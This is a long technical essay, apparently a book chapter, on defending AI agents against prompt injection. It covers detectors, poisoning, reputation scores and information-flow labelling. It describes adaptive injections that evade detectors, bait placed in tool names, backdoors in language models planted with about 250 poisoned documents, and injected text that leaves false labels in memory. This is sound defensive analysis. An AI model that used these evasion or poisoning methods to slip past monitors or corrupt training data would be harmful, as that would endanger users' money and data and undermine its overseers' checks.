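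Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker's text can fully control a model's output. If so, a model's verdict that a stranger's review is "harmless" provides no security guarantee. The assumption is pessimistic, since real detectors catch many attacks, but the adaptive tests suggest that it is not very hard to find attacks they miss.

Meta's LlamaFirewall includes a model judge, AlignmentCheck, that compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. In Meta's tests, the judge saw only the agent's own messages, without the web pages or e-mails, which reduced its exposure to injected text. If an agent sent to buy a tie starts writing a message containing a card number, the judge can flag the mismatch without having read the review that contained the injection. This is a better design than asking a judge whether the review looks safe, but it doesn't isolate the judge completely,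 because an agent influenced by an injection may repeat the attacker's arguments in its reasoning.

Any detector is safer to use if it can withdraw permission but never grant it, like the note audit in SA-CUA. An attacker can still exploit such a detector by setting it off deliberately. In one of Meta's worked examples, LlamaFirewall drops a whole web page from the agent's view when Prompt Guard finds an injection in it. In the bow tie shop, a rival seller could presumably write a review that was certain to trigger the detector, and customers' agents would no longer see the page with the tie. Removing only the offending review would prevent this, but the system would have to identify where the review begins and ends.

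### Whether detectors raise the attacker's cost

The usual argument for detectors is that they don't have to be perfect to be useful. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this. They consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence because they are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

The best evidence for this comes from Meta. Chennabasappa and colleagues used recordings of ten language models working through AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that includes prompt injections, to check which attacks LlamaFirewall would have stopped.

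| Protection | Attacks succeeding | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that had worked, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. Adding AlignmentCheck reduced successful attacks by 90% overall, but the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than with no detector, and AlignmentCheck also adds considerable delay. The two detectors miss the same attacks somewhat more often than chance would predict. If their misses had been unrelated, only about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded.

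The attacks were prerecorded and all of one known type, so they could not adapt to the detectors. Meta was also testing its own product. The results support using detectors against attackers who copy an injection from the internet and send it to everyone, and there are probably many of them. The results don't show how LlamaFirewall would fare against an attacker who had downloaded it first.

Neither study measures how much a detector adds to an attacker's costs. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware. That day might cost an attacker more than one customer's card number is worth, but it's a small expense if the attacker can reuse the same review against every agent with the same detector.

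Detectors can also help after an attack. Meta suggests using Prompt Guard to find patterns of misuse and identify the people responsible. An attacker who has to experiment on a live system will probably set off several alarms before she succeeds, and a shop that investigates those alarms could close her account. The shop loses this benefit if she can do all her experiments on her own copy of the detector.

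### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also be able to change what a detector learns, as well as the text it reads. This is called data poisoning, and spam filters had the problem long before language models did. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and others, 2008) showed that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make a filter called SpamBayes useless. The filter learned from mail that its users received, so the attacker only had to send them messages. Spam full of ordinary words taught the filter to associate those words with spam, and it began to block legitimate mail. A user who switches off the filter in response then receives all the spam as well.

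In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and others reported that huge training sets do not protect language models from poisoning, because the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

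Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, or that the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The attacker also has to get the documents past any selection the developer applies, and the study didn't test detectors. But the result suggests that developers can't rely on collecting more data alone to dilute the poison.

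A backdoor in a detector would be particularly hard to notice, because the detector could let through texts containing the attacker's secret phrase and still score normally on every benchmark, since none would contain that phrase. Detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 are trained partly on public datasets, so their developers depend on the people who compiled and labelled that data. Techniques exist for filtering out poisoned data, but Nasr and colleagues list poisoning defences among the many defences that later attacks have broken.

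An attacker may find it easier to influence the model's training after release. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on examples from the application where it will run, which improves accuracy and reduces false alarms. The bow tie shop would naturally use its customer reviews. If it labels every old review "harmless" because no one complained about it, the training data will include the attacker's reviews with that label.

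## Rating sources and tools by their past behaviour

A bow tie shop that labels old reviews "harmless" because nobody complained is already judging its reviewers by their history. A program can do this directly by counting how many of a reviewer's earlier reviews turned out to be harmless and ignoring the wording of the new one. An attacker can't improve this rating by rephrasing her text, but she can plan from her first post to build a good record, and a year of honest reviews takes her little effort.

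### Counting good and bad acts

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn a record into a score, intended for online markets such as eBay. If a seller has *g* good acts and *b* bad ones on record, the expected reliability of the next act is

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

The formula treats each act as the toss of a biased coin. Before the first toss, every bias is equally likely, so a newcomer scores 0.5. Each result then updates the probabilities of the possible biases, which follow a beta distribution, and the score is the mean of that distribution. Seven good acts and one bad one give a score of 8/10, or 0.8.

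After 98 good acts and no bad ones, a source's score is 99/100, or 0.99. Suppose a system trusts every source that scores at least 0.9. Ten bad acts lower the score to 99/110, which is exactly 0.9, so the source loses its trusted label only after the eleventh. A reviewer with 98 honest posts could therefore publish eleven injections as a trusted source, even if somebody detected and recorded every one.

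Jøsang and Ismail also let older acts count for less. Before adding each new act, the system multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 all acts count equally, and with λ = 0 only the latest act counts. The table applies their formula with λ = 0.9.

| | Nothing forgotten | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score a source can approach | 1 | 0.917 |
| Good acts a newcomer needs to reach 0.9 | 8 | 16 |
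| Bad acts that take a source with 98 good acts below 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| Good acts needed to reach 0.9 after a record of 50 bad ones | 458 | 38 |

With forgetting, the reviewer loses the trusted label after the first injection, but honest newcomers have to wait twice as long to earn theirs. An established seller who makes one mistake needs 16 good acts to recover, and with a threshold of 0.95 nobody could ever earn the label. A gentler forgetting factor of 0.99 causes less trouble for honest sellers but lets the reviewer publish six injections.

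Forgetting old acts also helps a habitual fraud, who can regain a trusted label in 38 acts instead of 458. The counts fade only with new acts, so an account that has been idle for years keeps its score, which makes it worth stealing.

### Learning from other people's reactions

The formula depends on reports of which acts were good, and in an open network those reports may be lies. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed weighting each report by the reputation of whoever made it. The paper addressed file-sharing networks, where strangers' computers ("peers") often supplied fake or damaged files.

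Each peer *i* subtracts its bad downloads from peer *j* from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the total over all peers, so that its opinions add up to 1. Call the result *c*ᵢⱼ. The network repeatedly updates every peer's trust value *t*:

new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) · Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ + *a* · *p*ⱼ

The sum passes trust from each peer to those that have served it well. The last term gives a fixed share of trust, set by the constant *a*, to a few peers that the designers trust in advance. The arithmetic is much the same as TrustRank's, but uses successful downloads instead of links. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

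Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust only in simulation, mostly on networks of about 100 peers. When 40% of the peers were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were bad without the system and about 10% with it. Part of that 10% came from honest peers, which were simulated as accidentally sending a bad file 5% of the time. The system needed some peers to be trusted in advance, because otherwise the malicious group could raise its own scores considerably.

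Attackers did better when they behaved well some of the time. In a network with 20 malicious peers and 53 honest ones, the malicious peers did the most damage by sending good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. Alternatively, some malicious peers could send only good files and use the reputation they earned to vouch for others that sent only bad ones. This took about 400 good uploads for every 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every malicious peer sent both good and bad files.

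Wikipedia offers a way to learn from people's reactions without asking them for ratings. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, raised an author's reputation when later authors kept her changes and lowered it when they undid them. One of their measures compares three versions of an article: the one before her edit, the one after it and a later one by somebody else. Writing *d* for the amount of editing that separates two versions, the edit's survival is

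[*d*(before, later) − *d*(after, later)] / *d*(before, after)

The result is +1 if the next author keeps the edit and changes nothing else, and −1 if he undoes it completely. The system scales the change in reputation by the size of the edit and the logarithm of the later author's reputation, and multiplies losses by about 19. A separate rule gives credit for new text that survives.

Adler and de Alfaro tuned their reputation system on the Italian Wikipedia and tested it on 4.8 million revisions of the French one. They scored each edit's author using only earlier events, then checked whether the edit lasted. Among registered authors, 5.7% of all editing, measured in words, was soon undone. For authors with low reputation, the share was 23.9%.

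An author's reputation is useful for deciding which edits to check first, but it makes a poor integrity label. If Wikipedia had distrusted every registered author with a low reputation, about three quarters of the editing it distrusted would have been work that lasted. It would also have trusted the people responsible for two thirds of the editing that was soon undone. Some of the undone editing was good, such as text that later news made outdated. Volunteers who rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, but only 16% of those by other authors. Even so, low reputation identified only about half of the bad, short-lived edits.

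A simple count of each author's edits predicted almost as well. Adler and de Alfaro rejected it because authors would start making pointless edits once they knew the count mattered. The same caution applies to their own results, because the authors in the test had no reputation score to try to raise. *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, by de Alfaro, Pye and Adler, describes their later system, which also rates individual words. Text gains reputation when several different high-reputation authors revise it, so a rating depends less on any one author's record.

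### Download warnings in Chrome

Google used past behaviour on a much larger scale to warn people about dangerous downloads. *CAMP* (Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes a system built into Chrome that rated Windows programs without examining their contents. Malware authors could alter a file until antivirus software no longer recognised it, but they often reused the same servers.

Chrome first checked each download against lists of known bad sites and trusted publishers, which settled about 70% of cases. For the rest, it sent Google the file's address, size and digital fingerprint, any signature, and the chain of links that had led to the file. Google looked up the history of each item, such as how many of the files it had previously analysed from the same site were malicious. If an item's history crossed a set threshold, Chrome showed a warning. It also warned about files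 with too little history, meaning files that Google had not analysed, that had no trusted signature and that did not come from a popular site.

In the first half of 2012, CAMP served about 200 million users and answered 8 to 10 million requests a day. Its overall accuracy reached 98.6%. It wrongly flagged 1 to 2% of harmless files and missed about 30% of malicious ones. Because most downloads are harmless, CAMP's accuracy, like Prismata's precision, is a poor measure of how much it missed. If CAMP wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, a system that approved everything would also have been about 98.6% accurate.

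CAMP was still valuable because it caught about 5 million malicious downloads a month that Google's existing list of bad sites had missed. Google had also set it to avoid false alarms. The error rates are approximate because they come from comparing CAMP with Google's automatic analysis of the files, which missed some malware. They also reflect the attackers of 2012, so they don't show how well Chrome checks downloads today.

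One criminal campaign shows how a history-based system can protect users from an attacker who keeps changing names. Over about two weeks, the campaign offered fake antivirus software from more than 13,000 domains. Half of the domains lasted less than seven minutes, and the files changed about every ten minutes. No list of bad domains could be updated fast enough, but CAMP warned users from the start because the files had no history. The criminals also used only five server addresses.

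### Comparing a tool's behaviour with its description

An agent's tools also have a history of past behaviour, which software can observe directly. WebMCP is a draft standard that lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. The bow tie shop might offer a tool called "checkout", while an advertising company's script on the same page registers another called "find_discount" and declares that the tool only reads data. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the browser check such declarations.

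While a tool runs, the browser records any data it sends out and any changes it makes to the page. If "find_discount" sends the customer's details to a server, its behaviour contradicts its declaration, and the browser lowers its rating at once. The agent sees the new rating with the tool's output and whenever it lists the available tools. There are three ratings:

- **Green:** the browser has verified which site registered the tool, and the tool has behaved as declared. The agent may use it directly.
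- **Yellow:** the browser has verified the site, but the tool declares that it changes things. A model checks its text first.
- **Red:** the tool has no valid registration or has broken its declaration. The system isolates or blocks it.

The browser also gives each script a secret credential for the tools it registers, and only a script with that credential can replace or remove those tools. Scripts that tried to overwrite or remove another script's tool succeeded in all 20 attempts when the browser did not use credentials, and never when it did.

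The ratings were much less effective against prompt injection. Lee and colleagues put injections into the tools' descriptions and into the content the tools returned, making 80 attempts of each kind at every level of defence.

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Ratings only | 71 | 38 |
| Ratings, with text removed by fixed rules | 25 | 2 |
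| Ratings, with a quarantined model reading the text | 0 | 2 |

Lee and colleagues explain that ratings alone made almost no difference because all the scripts on a page, including the advertiser's, run under the shop's own origin. Any script that registers a tool receives a valid credential, so the check on the tool's origin never fails. The credential proves that the same script still controls the tool, but not that the shop trusts the script. Lee and colleagues want browsers to record which script registered each tool, and site owners to declare which scripts they trust.

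The quarantined model stopped all 80 attacks through descriptions, but those attacks were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker who knew the model's instructions got past it with 15 of 16 attacks, usually after a single rewrite. The attacker moved the bait into the tool's name, and the agent called the tool because the name suited its task. Lee and colleagues suggest holding every call until the system has checked all the text the agent can see, including names.

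The experiments provide little evidence about the behaviour check. Lee and colleagues did not block tools that broke their declarations, and they report no error rate for the comparison. The check also comes too late to stop a first offence, because "find_discount" turns red only after the customer's details have reached the advertiser's server.

Lowering a tool's rating doesn't undo the effect of text the tool has already returned. In one test, a tool returned text instructing the agent to make a bank transfer, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time. Removing the tool when the agent moved to another page reduced this only to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation. When the system also withdrew trust from everything the tool had returned, no attack succeeded.

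### Patience before one valuable betrayal

Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

The backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, took more than two years to prepare. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project's overworked maintainer useful improvements, while other accounts, possibly run by the same people, pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, after hundreds of contributions, released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it that year while investigating why logins had become about half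 a second slower. Most systems had not yet installed the affected versions.

Any score based on past contributions would have been near its maximum when Jia Tan released the backdoor. GitHub's integrity filter would not have helped, because it gives its top level to code that a maintainer has merged, and Jia Tan was a maintainer. Checks for stolen accounts would have found nothing, because no one had stolen the account.

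An attacker can also stay below the threshold indefinitely. Kamvar and colleagues describe a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth file and otherwise behaves perfectly, and they acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address this attack. The peer's beta score would settle at 0.99, the same as that of the reviewer with 98 honest posts.

To counter this, Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to valuable transactions, so that a hundred honest sales of bow ties would do little to qualify a seller of expensive paintings. This makes a good record harder to build, but a patient attacker may still be willing to build one. Reputation deters an attacker only while keeping the account is worth more than cheating once, so it helps to limit what can be gained by cheating. The customer can cap what her agent may spend, and a software project can require a second person to approve every release,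 however long the first has served.

### False and fresh identities

EigenTrust is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates many false identities. It sends 10% of downloads to peers with no reputation so that newcomers can earn one. An attacker can fill this group with thousands of fake peers, discard each one after a single bad upload, and crowd out the honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create, for instance by asking users to read distorted text from an image. That was a reasonable barrier in 2003, but software can now read such images. Payments or verified phone numbers would be harder to produce in bulk, but requiring them would also put off some honest users.

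Wikipedia's system limits the effect of false identities by giving new accounts little influence. Under Adler and de Alfaro's settings, an author with the highest possible reputation has about 105 times the weight of a new account. At most ten later revisions affect the credit for a piece of text, so a crowd of new accounts can add little credit to any single contribution. The accounts could presumably still build up reputations slowly by preserving one another's text in articles that few people read.

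Somebody with a bad record can also abandon it and register again. The beta formula rewards this, because it gives newcomers a score of 0.5, which is higher than that of anyone with more bad acts than good ones. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change identity. EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, and Adler and de Alfaro start them close to it, which removes the incentive to re-register. But honest newcomers then look the same as proven offenders, which is one reason so much of the editing by low-reputation authors on Wikipedia was good. CAMP's warnings about files with no history caused the same problem for small software developers, who could avoid it by having a recognised authority certify their signature.

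### False reports

An attacker may prefer to damage someone else's record. If a rival seller can report the bow tie shop as fraudulent, and customers' agents act on the reports, the rival can take the shop's business without attacking its customers.

The designs limit such reports in different ways. In EigenTrust, the worst one peer can do to another is give it no trust, which has the same effect as never having dealt with it. CAMP discarded suspicious requests, such as those from an address that sent too many, and kept the browsers' reports separate from the results of its own file analysis. On Wikipedia, an author who wants to discredit another has to undo her work publicly, and if later authors restore it, his reputation suffers instead. This works because other people watch the same articles. It wouldn't work for complaints about private e-mails, which other people can't see.

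Automatic observation can also attribute bad behaviour to the wrong tool. Lee and colleagues admit that when the page changes while a tool is running, their monitor may be unable to identify the tool responsible. An advertiser's script could presumably change the page whenever the shop's own tool was running, until that tool's rating turned red. The customer's agent would then refuse to use the genuine checkout.

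### Why accidents are easier to predict

The coin-toss model fits accidental errors fairly well. A supplier who gets one invoice in fifty wrong will probably have the same clerk and software next month, so the past error rate is a good estimate of the future one. The errors also fall on large and small invoices more or less at random.

An attacker can build a good record and then choose when to exploit it. Suppose a seller fills 99 orders for $20 bow ties honestly and then keeps the money for a $10,000 order. She has behaved well in 99% of her transactions but has stolen 83% of the money that customers sent her. A higher score would not have protected the last customer, and her good score may have persuaded him to place such a large order.

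A bad record is more informative than a good one, if the reports are genuine, because an attacker has little reason to fake a bad record for herself. Past behaviour, like a detector's verdict, is therefore safer to use for withdrawing permissions than for granting them. The reviewer whose last post contained an injection should lose her trusted label, but 98 honest posts don't justify giving a model access to the customer's card number while it reads the next one.

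## Combining ratings, passing them on and raising them

The reviewer with 98 honest posts has a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 that her next post is harmless. If a detector flags that post, the system has two ratings that disagree and needs a rule for combining them. It also needs a rule for labelling whatever the agent writes after reading the post, and another for deciding when, if ever, the agent may act on something in the post.

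### Why adding up evidence is unsafe

The textbook way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds from one source by the strength of the next. (Programs usually add the logarithms, which comes to the same thing.) If the detector's warning is 50 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless post, it counts 50 to 1 against the post:

99/1 × 1/50 = 1.98

Odds of 1.98 to 1 equal a probability of 1.98/2.98, or about 66%. A system that trusts anything more likely harmless than not would let the post through despite the warning.

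The threshold is part of the problem, because a 34% chance of an attack is far too high when the customer's card is at stake. If a stolen card harms her a thousand times as much as an ignored review, the system should trust a post only when the odds that it is honest are better than 1,000 to 1. But a stricter threshold only increases the number of honest posts an attacker needs to get past the detector. Under the beta formula, a source with *g* good acts and no bad ones has odds of *g* + 1 to 1. The attacker needs 50 honest posts to outweigh the warning at the 50% threshold, and about 50,000 at the stricter one. Few people would write that many reviews, but a program could.

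A second problem is that the 99 to 1 ratio comes from the coin-toss model, which doesn't fit an attacker who plans ahead. She is as likely as an honest customer to have a good record, so the record doesn't help tell them apart and should get no weight. The sum instead gives it a weight of 99, which cancels the only signal that detected the attack.

### Taking the lowest rating

A safer rule is to give content the lowest of its ratings, as Prismata does with its two permissions. With only two labels, any one signal can make the content untrusted, however good the other evidence is. The reviewer's flagged post is untrusted whether she has written 98 honest reviews or 98,000. To have a post trusted, she has to get past every signal, including the one she finds hardest.

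A program can take the lowest of several ratings only if they are comparable. A history score of 0.99 means that an estimated 99% of acts are good, while a detector score of 0.99 may mean that the text is almost certainly an attack. Each signal therefore needs its own threshold to turn its score into a label, and the program then compares the labels.

Requiring content to pass every signal increases false distrust. Suppose four signals each wrongly distrust 5% of harmless content, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of harmless content then passes all four, so the system wrongly distrusts 18.5% of it. With ten such signals, that share would rise to 40%. The share is smaller if the signals tend to make the same mistakes.

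One bad signal with a veto can also make the whole system unusable. In Fomin's tests, Deepset's classifier flagged 99.8% of indirect attacks but also 82.4% of harmless texts. If it had a veto, the system would block at least 82.4% of such harmless texts, however good the other signals were. Bayes' rule would give the classifier's warnings little weight, because they are only 1.2 times (99.8/82.4) as likely for an attack as for a harmless text. A designer who uses vetoes should therefore give one to a detector only if it rarely flags harmless text of the kind the agent reads. A source label can almost always have a veto, because the attacker's wording can't change it.

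Adding up evidence is still useful where a mistake does little damage. For example, it could rank suspicious reviews for the shop's staff to check, much as Wikipedia's reputation scores can, because a person then makes the decision.

### Detector thresholds that depend on the source

A designer might want a rule between a sum and a veto, so that a detector is stricter with content from strangers than with content from colleagues. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule as part of an operating system for agents that would sit between an agent and its model, tools and memory.

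AgentKernel first tags each piece of incoming text, according to its origin, with one of five trust levels: system, user, tool, external source or "untrusted". A filter then checks the text for known attack phrases. A small language model classifies whatever gets through, with a stricter threshold for text from less trusted sources. A last check looks for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

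Setting a detector's threshold according to the source is a way of adding up evidence. If the detector tolerates a higher score from a colleague than from a stranger, the colleague's good standing offsets part of the warning. AgentKernel limits this effect by using a few fixed levels, so the bow tie reviewer can't keep gaining trust with each honest post. But the detector is still weaker against anyone who reaches a higher level.

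That may not require a stolen account. Zou and colleagues give messages from agents with verified identities more initial trust than messages from unverified origins. Suppose the customer's agent asks a verified shopping agent to compare bow ties, and the shopping agent reads the malicious review and repeats it. The identity check confirms which agent sent the message but not who wrote the words, so the classifier treats the injection more leniently than it would have on the shop's own page. Keeping the review's original label on the repeated text would prevent this.

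For permissions, the same design uses the strict rule. An agent may do only what the developer, the operator and the current context all allow:

*S* = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

If the developer allows reading, writing and sending, the operator allows reading and writing, and the context allows reading and sending, the agent may only read. No one party can add a permission that another does not allow.

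Zou and colleagues report no error rates for the thresholds and say that tests of performance and security under realistic workloads are still pending. They acknowledge that an attacker who understands the classifier could write text it misses. AgentKernel is therefore a useful example of the rule but provides no evidence that the rule works. A convincing test would measure both kinds of error for each source level and include attacks relayed by trusted senders.

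### How FIDES passes labels on

Combining ratings gives a piece of content one label when it arrives. When an agent then summarises the content, quotes it or makes decisions after reading it, the results need labels too. The rule that assigns those labels is called propagation.

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the traditional rule: a result takes the least trusted label of anything that went into it. Security researchers call this operation a join and write it ⊔. With T for trusted and U for untrusted,

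T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

A summary of nine pages from the shop and one customer review is therefore untrusted. How much the review contributed doesn't matter, because one sentence is enough for an injection.

A label can have more than two possible values. An integrity label could list everyone who might have written to a document, and the join of several such labels would be the union of their lists. FIDES also tracks secrecy by listing the people who may read each item, and the join of these labels keeps only the names on every list. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

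Just before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a fixed policy. Costa and colleagues give two main examples:

- **Consequential actions:** the call may proceed only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Secrecy:** a call that sends information out may proceed only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it.

The second policy limits what a prompt injection can achieve but doesn't prevent one. An attacker might get the agent to send an unwanted e-mail, but not to send the contents of a private file to somebody outside the file's list of readers. Neither policy relies on a model's opinion, so the attacker can't pass the check by persuading a model. The guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly. Somebody who can watch which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about the data from its choices.

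### One review taints the conversation

An ordinary agent sends the entire conversation to the model at every step, so the join rule leads to what researchers call label creep, which is also a drawback of Biba's low-water mark policy. Once the agent has opened one review, it can no longer place the order, even if the review only praised the silk and had no effect on the model's output. Nothing later in the conversation can restore the label, since joining U with any number of trusted items still gives U.

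FIDES tries to avoid it with variables like those in Willison's design, but hides only the parts of a tool's result that are less trusted than the conversation so far. In Costa and colleagues' example, a user wants her three latest e-mails sent to a colleague as a chat message. The planner stores the e-mails in a variable and passes it to the messaging tool without seeing the text. A suitable policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the body. If the user wants a summary instead, a quarantined model writes it into another variable. An injection could still make the summary empty or false, but couldn't change who receives it.

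Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which could still open its variables and read the attacks. With the checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few successes, but the researchers examined those by hand and rejected them, in some cases because the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing secret. The zero therefore means only that no injection broke the policy, and an injection could still cause harm that the policy doesn't forbid.

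The labels were also ideal. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack arrived in a field labelled trusted. This is a fair way to test propagation by itself, but it leaves out the errors a real labeller would make.

The next table gives the share of harmless tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
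|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows label creep, with the ordinary agent going from completing nearly every Slack task to completing a fifth of them. Travel tasks avoided this drop because the policy let most travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, provided no secrets leaked. With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables better. Both models are old now, so current ones might narrow the gap further.

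Better models can't remove all of it. In about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, by the researchers' count, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. In many of those banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the label, so the policy blocks the payment, as it is designed to do.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden each transaction's description, which a stranger could have written, but left the amounts and dates visible. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone and changed the password without opening the description. The task therefore succeeded and the conversation stayed trusted. The agent broke no rule, but a customer might have preferred it to look more closely before acting.

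### Keeping only the labels that mattered

The review about silk tainted the conversation without affecting the purchase. If a system could tell which inputs influenced a result, it could ignore the labels of the rest. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to do this. With two labels, it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
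2. A program calculates how probable that answer would be if the model had only the trusted documents.
3. If the answer is almost as probable without the untrusted documents, the program discards them, and the model writes a new answer from the trusted ones alone.
4. The system returns the new answer with a trusted label. Otherwise it keeps the untrusted label.

"Almost as probable" means that

*U*(answer, all documents) − *U*(answer, trusted documents) ≤ λ

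where *U* is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. A larger λ discards more documents. The researchers found that accuracy depended heavily on choosing λ well.

In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York. A trusted source gives 8.4 million, and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. The model can answer from the trusted source alone, so the answer needn't inherit the untrusted label.

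Siddiqui and colleagues ran three tests with models from Meta's Llama 2 family. In the first, each of 64 questions came with 14 made-up records, and the method had to find which combinations of records were enough to answer it. It got 55 questions completely right, with 16,384 possible combinations for each. When asked which records they had used, the smaller model was right 1.6% of the time and the larger one 12.7%, so a designer shouldn't rely on a model's own account of its sources.

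The second test used pairs of reliable and fake news articles. The smaller model improved the label for 57% of the questions where an improvement was possible. But in 23% of the cases where the method improved a label, it had dropped a label that the correct answer needed.

In the third test, which is the closest to an agent at work, the label was more permissive than the baseline's in over 85% of cases. The researchers emphasise this result, which comes from 40 conversations they wrote by hand. In 20 of them the answer needed the untrusted document, so no improvement was possible. The percentage can only sensibly refer to the other 20, each of which is worth five percentage points. The tests also generally judged influence using the correct answer from the dataset instead of one written by the model, which probably made the job easier. The result shows that the idea can work, but 20 short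 conversations are too few to predict how often it would help a real agent.

A wrong judgement does little harm to security because of the third step. If an injection causes the program to wrongly judge that the malicious review had no influence, the program deletes the review and the model writes its answer again without it. The new answer may be worse, but it can't contain the review's words. At most, the attacker can affect which of two answers the system uses. This protection assumes that the original labels are right, since the program wouldn't delete a review labelled as trusted.

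RTBAS, a system that Zhong, Chen and others described in 2025, applies the same idea to an agent's tool calls. A "screener" selects the parts of the conversation that a call depends on. The screener is either a language model acting as a judge or a method that uses attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the model's output. If the labels on the selected parts satisfy the policy, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the user has to confirm it. The researchers reported that on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped all targeted attacks and agents under attack completed only 2% fewer tasks.

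Those attacks were not written to fool the screeners, and a judge that reads the conversation also reads the injection. The harm from a fooled screener depends on what the program does with the text the screener dismisses. If the program hides that text before the model decides on the call, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the mistake only makes the system less useful. If the program drops the label but leaves the text where the model can read it, the attacker's review becomes trusted input.

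### Labels on stored memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a note can outlast any record of where it came from. If the bow tie review leads the agent to save "the customer wants parcels sent to 14 Mill Lane", the agent may use that address months later, when the review is no longer there for a detector to check. Designs such as MemLineage and AgentKernel therefore also label stored memory.

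Zou and colleagues show why one label per session is too crude. Suppose a session contains a preference stated by the user, a private e-mail and an excerpt from a web page. The e-mail is secret and the excerpt is untrusted, so the session's join is both secret and untrusted. The agent can then make little use even of the user's harmless preference. AgentKernel would instead label each note separately. It divides the conversation into segments by source, finds which segments support a note, and searches for the least restrictive label under which the note still holds. The search allows a small loss of accuracy, λ, as Siddiqui and colleagues' method does.

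AgentKernel's version is riskier than Siddiqui and colleagues' method, which writes the answer again after removing the untrusted documents. AgentKernel's published procedure has no such step, so it labels a note that the model wrote with everything in its context. If the attacker words her review so that the program credits the Mill Lane address to the user, her text stays in memory under the user's label. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that content designed to blur the boundary between segments could cause a note to be labeled as more trustworthy than it is, and they rely on limits on the agent's actions to contain the damage. Those limits help less if the agent is allowed to place orders, which need an address. Rewriting each note from only the segments it is credited to would remove most of the added risk, but would require another model call per note.

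AgentKernel also marks retrieved memories as data that the agent must not treat as instructions. This is worth doing, but it guarantees no more than a defensive prompt does.

### Raising a label safely

An agent that could never act on anything from an untrusted source would be of limited use, so it sometimes has to take a value from such a source, check it and treat the result as trusted. This is called endorsement. It is the only step that breaks the join rule by design, so attackers will concentrate on it.

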